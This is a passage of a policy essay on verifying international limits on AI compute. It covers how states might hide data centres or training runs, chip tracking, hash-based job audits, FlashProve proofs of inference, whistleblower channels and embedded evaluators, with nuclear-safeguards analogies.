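A centrifuge enrichment plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and needs fairly little electricity, but it releases tiny uranium particles with an unusual mix of isotopes, which can stay on surfaces for years. Chips leave no isotopic trace, so once an operator has removed them from a building, swabs cannot show that they were there or what they calculated.

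High power use makes a data centre harder to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the operator has to remove. They add that a state might generate the power secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. High power use does not guarantee discovery either. Iraq enriched some of its uranium with electromagnetic separators, which use a lot of electricity, and foreign governments did not recognise them until after the Gulf War.

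*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. The table combines its findings with the time each site would need, at 40 per cent utilisation, to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The lower figure is the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> |
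|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1–0.13 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so a tower beside one is a useful clue. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

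Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Millions of commercial customers each use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state tried to hide one, inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure is based on a single study of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

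How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's compute threshold. A site just small enough to avoid satellite detection would need more than nine months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only three days for one of 10<sup>24</sup>. Better algorithms make every agreement harder to verify, because they let a smaller site train an equally capable model.

### Hiding from the satellites

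A state could also put its data centre where satellites cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only with long delays and at a cost that would be justified only if secrecy were the main aim. Heat would rarely reveal the site except in very shallow or calm water. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and few ships lay power cables, and those ships broadcast their positions.

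Purchases may therefore reveal more about hidden data centres than photographs do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade each of them. But a state that builds underground or underwater has to involve more contractors, which leaves further evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly treats images as one tool among several, providing an independent check on permits and company statements.

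A large project also needs many staff. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers on three leading models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Anyone working on a secret project might talk to a whistleblower programme or a foreign intelligence service. Fewer people will probably know about such a project as AI systems take over more of the research, though someone will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

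Baker and colleagues put more trust in tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, which does not depend on the size of the building. As a safety margin, they also suggest setting the threshold for each kind of cheating at half the overall limit, because a violator might do half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and the other half at a declared site.

### How many chips could be missing

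The number of untraced chips limits the size of any hidden cluster. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced worldwide to a particular company. About 1.1 million more are in China, and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. This is a loose limit, because a million chips would be enough for ten of the largest clusters in the table.

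The AI Futures Project gives a lower figure for its *AI 2040* scenario, in which China and the United States jointly trace chips through the records of manufacturers and their customers. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that this effort would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80 per cent interval, and the AI Futures Project says its members disagree about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

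If the world's stock is now about 30 million H100-equivalents, that range is 30,000 to 420,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about three months on 30,000 H100-equivalents and about a week on 420,000. Tracing 98.5 per cent of the chips would therefore not be enough to rule out a hidden training run above a fixed threshold.

The AI Futures Project cares more about who wins a long race. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because research also takes compute. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary agreement. It becomes weaker if spies or published papers give the secret project everyone else's algorithms, and it fails if dangerous models need so little compute that they can be trained on a university's hardware.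 Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements would then be impossible, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

### Many small sites

A violator might avoid needing a large building by training a model at several distant sites that exchange data only occasionally, which developers have been learning to do. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a developer who uses many sites, each too small to require registration under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

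Rahman concludes that such a network could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. With an ordinary broadband connection, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster, and the extra cost grows steeply for larger runs. These results are extrapolations. The largest published run of the kind Rahman modelled used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a twentieth of 10<sup>25</sup>. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds but much less confident about the exact costs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

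Satellites and power meters would do little to detect such a network, and Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much. A chip register would work better, because spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power and so requires more chips. The network would also need people to install and repair the equipment at every site.

Scher and colleagues' institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since tightened its definition of a cluster that owners must register. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to the limit on computing power. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret network and require five times as many sites. It considers it highly unlikely that tens of thousands of sites could stay secret.

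If that were not enough, governments could lower the size limit for unregistered clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive, since inspectors would have to follow smaller groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more sceptical critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing that nobody could govern without controlling computing in general. The paper suggests that if distributed training keeps improving, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade.

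The objection is strong against any plan that relies on spotting buildings, but weaker against chip tracking, at least while large runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. The register would still have to record even small lots accurately, and many chips sold before it opened may never be recorded.

### Secret chip factories

A state that could make its own chips in secret would not need to divert any. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for the most advanced chips, because the factories are too large and complex and depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. If less advanced chips became good enough for a violation, secret factories would become more practical. Even then, the researchers expect the factories to be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

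A more likely source of undeclared chips is a known factory that reports only part of its output. China has its own chip designers, such as Huawei, and a manufacturer, SMIC, so a register based on Nvidia's sales and TSMC's production would miss part of China's supply. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Scher and colleagues propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, which demands much more of a government than declaring its data centres.

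### Three inspections or seven

Some doubt will remain under any of these schemes, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

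The two numbers, three and seven inspections, reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than seismology. Suppose instruments recorded 20 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them was a test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 15 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Either chance could deter a cautious government but would not satisfy someone who wanted proof. The talks also stalled on other points, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

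Daley applies the lesson to a hypothetical agreement in which China and the United States declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building, without limiting either. Both could accept some risk of a hidden run if they expected any lead to be brief. But if one side believed that a short lead could become permanent, it might not tolerate even a small hidden cluster, and a side that was ahead would have little reason to join.

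The same disagreement affects how people read the technical estimates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips. These findings are compatible, because a state can be confident about the data centres it knows of in another country and still be unsure whether there are others. Reducing that uncertainty would take more inspections, and Daley warns that all additional assurance may also expose information the inspected state has good reason to protect.

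## Whether accounting can replace access to facilities and code

Inspectors looking for hidden chips need access to a whole country. Accounting is meant to require much less access at declared data centres, where inspectors would rely on meters and agreed records without seeing the code. How much access they actually need depends on the rule they are enforcing. They can count a company's chips without learning much about its research, but they can't find out whether a model is dangerous unless someone runs it.

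### What inspectors need for each rule

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors may have to confirm that declared jobs ran as described, that the models, data and code they used have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A broad agreement needs all four, but a narrower rule can omit some. The table applies this reasoning to several possible rules, starting with the one that exposes the least of a developer's work.

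| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the chips a party owns | Nobody has undeclared chips | Inventories and any suspected sites |
| Ban on large training runs | No large group of chips is training a model | Inventories, plus meters or job records that separate training from other work |
| Cap on research compute | What each large job was for | Job records, some code and the researchers' explanations |
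| Duty to test models | The model passed and is the one in use | The model itself, while it runs |
| Ban on certain uses | Nobody is using a permitted model for forbidden work | Samples of prompts and replies |

Inspectors can verify a ban on large training runs without knowing which customers a data centre served or what outputs they received, as long as they can tell that the work was not training. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify jobs for the inspectors, or that manufacturers could lock chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training.

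Some duties are even easier to verify. If a company must serve customers the model it advertises, inspectors only need to check the replies customers receive. They can ignore the company's other data centres, because nothing that happens there would excuse a reply from a different model.

The table ranks rules by how much they expose of a developer's secrets. A government might rank them differently, because it may also care about where inspectors can go. To enforce a chip cap, inspectors must be able to visit suspicious buildings anywhere in the country, as under the Additional Protocol. They could verify a safety test in a single room, but they would need the model weights there, which are the company's most valuable file.

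### What a rival learns from a meter

Even a coarse meter reveals information that a competitor would pay for. A rival who saw a site's electricity readings would learn when a large training run began, how often it failed and when it ended. If the rival also knew that the site had 50,000 H100s, it could estimate from a 58-day run that the model was trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It could also use monthly totals to see how fast the developer was adding chips, and the hours spent on inference to guess roughly how many customers the developer had.

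The meter readings would contain too little data to reveal the model's weights. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has a meter on each of its 12,500 servers, and each meter records one four-byte number an hour. Together, the meters would produce 36 megabytes in a 30-day month. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, so even an accomplice who could encode them in the readings would need more than 4,000 years to get them out.

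A fast current probe on a single chip, taking a million two-byte readings a second, produces two terabytes of data in less than 12 days. The readings do not normally contain the weights, but an accomplice could smuggle out a large amount of secret data in them by varying the chip's power use. Inspectors who use such probes should therefore analyse the readings inside the building and take away only the result, such as whether the monitor raised an alarm.

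Operators could also ask for a delay before anyone outside sees the totals. A few weeks would make the figures less useful to competitors, but three months would let a developer with 50,000 chips finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations before inspectors knew it had started.

### Two data centres with the same totals

The more serious complaint about coarse accounts is that they give inspectors too little information. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that neither a model's total training operations nor the split between training and inference would be enough to catch a state that cheats in secret.

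Compute totals don't show which model was run or what it was used for. Two data centres could each report 30 million chip-hours of inference in a month while one serves customers with a model that has passed its safety tests and the other runs an untested model, or uses the tested one to plan cyberattacks.

Cankaya has in mind rules that go well beyond limits on compute. Developers might have to keep a model's written reasoning readable by its supervisors, report new models during training, and get approval before using a model, even internally. Governments might also ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect would be using an approved model for a banned purpose, because both the model and the hardware would be as declared. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time the chips run an input through a model). A system that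 could detect this misuse could also detect unapproved models and hidden training.

There is still a good case for starting with totals. Cankaya assumes the worst possible opponent, a government that conspires with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. A first agreement might have a more modest purpose. Companies could also begin compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) with records they mostly already have. A cap on chips is meant to slow everyone down, so which model each chip runs matters less. Evidence about individual jobs also cannot replace the count of chips, which Cankaya's design leaves to other methods.

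The objection is right about any rule that depends on which model is running or why, which includes most rules that let people continue to use powerful AI. The objection is much weaker for a cap on chips. A cap on research compute is an intermediate case, because it limits a total, but the auditor has to classify individual jobs to calculate that total.

Cankaya does not demand certainty. The proposal borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", who cheats only when the odds of staying hidden are good enough. Inspectors can deter such an opponent if

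probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, a detection probability above 10 per cent would be enough to deter it. This favours random sampling and makes imperfect totals more useful than they first appear. The argument is much weaker if a government believes cheating would give it a permanent lead.

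### Only hashes leave the building

To collect evidence about every job without exposing it, Cankaya separates recording from checking. The procedure has five steps.

1. Network taps copy the data that passes between the servers and the outside, and calculate hashes of it.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and ask about the work behind them.
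4. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed checking room inside the data centre. Computers there confirm that it fits the hashes, rerun the job and test it against the agreed rules.
5. The inspectors receive only an answer in an agreed form, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

The operator cannot change the data without changing its hash, so inspectors can recheck old records with better software. Falsified data would have to pass future tests as well as current ones.

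Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each makes its own small computers for the sensitive steps and the two sets check each other's results. The two sides share only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the same light to both, and experts can take these parts apart and examine them. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

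The design protects code but requires a heavy physical presence. Inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. They would also install sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds, watch the cables and guard the perimeter. A West German plant manager worried about espionage in 1967 might have found this worse than occasional visits from IAEA inspectors, even though the inspectors would learn less.

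Cankaya aims for a system that engineers could install within weeks or months and that costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. These are requirements for a design that nobody has yet built. Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes and asks whether trying to identify every job is too ambitious.

One unsolved problem is what to do when a hash fails to match. The cause might be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheater can hide among the errors, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties would have to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Deliberate faults could also leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would need to limit these faults.

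Another difficulty is that the stored data may include a patient's medical history or a government's secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to processing costs. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own records, or having the inspectors use the hashes to choose a small sample that the operator must keep. A short storage period would protect customers but lose much of the benefit of checking old records again with better tests.

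### Guarded computers and secure chips

If an agreement requires models to be tested, the simplest arrangement is a small cluster of computers that both sides guard. The operator brings the model and the inspectors bring their tests. They examine the machines, run the tests with no connection to the outside, read the results together and then erase the memory, so that neither the weights nor the test questions leave the room.

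The cluster can be quite small. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a trillion-parameter model, although re-executing even 1 per cent of a large training run takes far more computing power than these chips provide. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to do, and each side would have to satisfy itself that the other had not hidden a transmitter or altered a chip.

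Security features inside the chips offer another approach. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its software carries an approved signature. Confidential Computing uses encryption to hide data from the computer's owner while the chip works on it, and lets the chip sign a statement identifying the program it is running. An inspector could then check a job in the data centre where it ran, without moving the model to another building.

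Some versions of these features are already common, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But they were designed mainly to protect customers from hackers, and under a treaty they would have to withstand a government that might control the chip's manufacturer. If existing chips are not secure enough, their owners would have to replace them. Cankaya would treat any advanced chip as untrustworthy unless the side relying on it had made it domestically.

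### What FlashProve can prove

Mathematical methods could reduce this need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, but such proofs have long been far too slow for large AI models. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described them as infeasible at that size and proposed a check that needs less computation, based on techniques for private inference.

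In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. The company's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

The operator first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. Creating it takes about 39 minutes, and it then covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). For each reply, the operator can prove that the committed weights generated it, at a rate of about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds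 without access to the weights. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

Making the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Nobody would prove every reply at that rate, but inspectors could ask for a sample. FlashProve makes its proofs after the replies, so an operator could record hashes of all its requests and then prove the ones that inspectors drew at random. The table assumes that proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, the average in Pogorelec's account, and that the service answers a million requests of similar length a day.

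| Requests proved | Proofs a day | Extra GPU time | Chance of catching a substitution in 1% of replies | In 0.1% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 7,200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 72% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 720 | 1,389 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1 in 7,200 | 139 | 1% | 75% | 13% |

An operator that regularly replaced 1 per cent of replies would very likely be caught within a week, even if the proofs added only 1 per cent to the cost. Sampling therefore makes the method much more practical than it appears from the headline figure, as long as the operator cannot change its records after the sample is drawn.

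A more immediate limit is that each FlashProve request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An AI agent working on a program for several hours processes far more. The system could also contain mistakes. Its designers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec explains that people still have to confirm that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

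A proof also shows only which weights produced a reply, not whether those weights are safe or what the data centre's other chips were doing. A regulator could combine it with the guarded cluster by testing a model once, recording its fingerprint and then demanding proofs that the same model was serving customers. The regulator would still need meters and an account of all the chip-hours to show that the site was not also training another model. FlashProve proves only inference, so inspectors would still have to check declared training by re-execution.

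### Asking the staff

People who work on a project know things that meters don't record, and asking them requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which they consider among the methods states could use soonest. They also count the work of national intelligence agencies as a check.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays successful whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fine. Baker and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers contributed to about $2 billion or more of the agency's fines in 2023.

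An engineer in a hostile state would run greater risks than an American banker, because the government might be watching the engineer's phone and computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant employees to an office the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. States could also offer whistleblowers asylum.

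Employees can help even if they have never heard of a violation. In one arrangement, an engineer reads the company's declaration about the engineer's own project on a screen. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see it. The engineer then tells the inspectors whether the declaration is accurate. The inspectors take away only a hash, which shows that the engineer read the same declaration the company submitted.

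Interviews are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If 300 people knew and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 per cent, and probably lower because the company would choose the most loyal. A secret data centre involves builders, suppliers and accountants as well as researchers, whereas a few engineers might be able to forge a training record. Interviews therefore protect better against hidden sites than against false accounts.

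Interviews can also become espionage, since engineers know their company's methods. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the permitted questions, and employees could tell their company if inspectors went beyond them. To discourage false allegations, inspectors would pay rewards only after confirming an allegation independently. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but a government could easily abuse the technology.

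### Who keeps the books

Nuclear safeguards in the European Community also divide the work between the IAEA's outside inspectors and Euratom's own, partly to settle the West German complaint about espionage. Euratom already had inspectors under a 1957 treaty, and its members did not want the IAEA to repeat all their work. In 1973, Euratom, the IAEA and the seven Community members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement that gave both organizations a role. It took effect in 1977.

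Under the agreement, plant operators keep records and report to Euratom. Euratom maintains the accounts, inspects the plants and reports to the IAEA, which verifies Euratom's findings. The agreement provides for the IAEA to make independent measurements, so it does not have to rely on Euratom's word. Where possible, IAEA inspectors work by observing Euratom's inspectors, but they can do more if they find it essential and urgent. The two bodies still duplicated a good deal of work, and in 1992 they agreed to share more of their equipment and inspection tasks.

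An AI agreement could copy this structure. A company would keep its compute accounts, a national body such as the UK AI Security Institute would inspect them, and an international body would verify the national findings. The people who saw code and job records would then be citizens of the company's own country, subject to that country's trade secret laws. Foreign inspectors would see the conclusions and repeat some of the measurements.

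Foreign inspectors would not need to repeat many of a national institute's checks to detect large-scale fabrication. Suppose the institute reports that it checked 300 chips and found them all in place. If it invented 10 per cent of those checks, inspectors who repeated 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. If it invented 1 per cent, their chance would be about 27 per cent.

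Euratom served several governments, so a German official who wanted to hide plutonium would have had to deceive Belgian, Dutch and Italian colleagues. An American or Chinese national institute lacks this safeguard because it answers to a single government, which may itself want to cheat. A private auditor has a conflict of interest if the company it audits also pays its fees. Auditors could satisfy domestic regulators, but a rival state would have little reason to rely on them.

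Brazil and Argentina may offer a closer model for two rivals. In 1991 they set up a joint nuclear agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants, while the IAEA verifies the results. The equivalent for AI would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which would be easier to accept if they were there to read meters and count chips rather than to read code.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

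In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Part of his plan was to place outside evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, which is almost the opposite of inspection at strategic points. Anthropic promised such evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

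*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader control of the pace of development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

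Embedding evaluators with an employee's access goes considerably further than Anthropic's position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked developers to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their safety tests and risk reports. Such a reviewer works mainly from what the company has written, while someone with an employee's access can also ask a researcher what an experiment was for. Under a cap on research compute, embedded evaluators would therefore provide information about the purpose of experiments that meters can't record.

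David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by burdening smaller competitors. Sacks had already criticised a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that treated models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier systems. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also doubted that a law was needed, arguing that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

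Sacks has a point about the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that the rule would soon reach well beyond a few large developers, and a small company would find it harder than Anthropic does to accommodate resident evaluators. This is a reason to raise the threshold or exempt small companies, but it does not show that the largest developers can be trusted to report on themselves. The argument that they can slow down voluntarily is weaker, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor.

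In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who wants stricter rules, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He does agree with Amodei that complying with an AI law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

Embedded evaluators also risk capture by the company they evaluate. They would work beside its staff every day and depend on them for explanations, and they might hesitate to write a report that would end the arrangement. A government could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on the industry, and moving them between companies every year or two.

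None of that would make the evaluators acceptable to a rival state. Anthropic is unlikely to give a Chinese official an employee's access, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to give an American official the same access. Each country could place its own evaluators in its own laboratories and send their findings to the other side, as Euratom sends its findings to the IAEA. But the IAEA can reweigh a container if it doubts Euratom's figure, whereas Chinese inspectors would have to see the code to check an American evaluator's report that a project was safety research.
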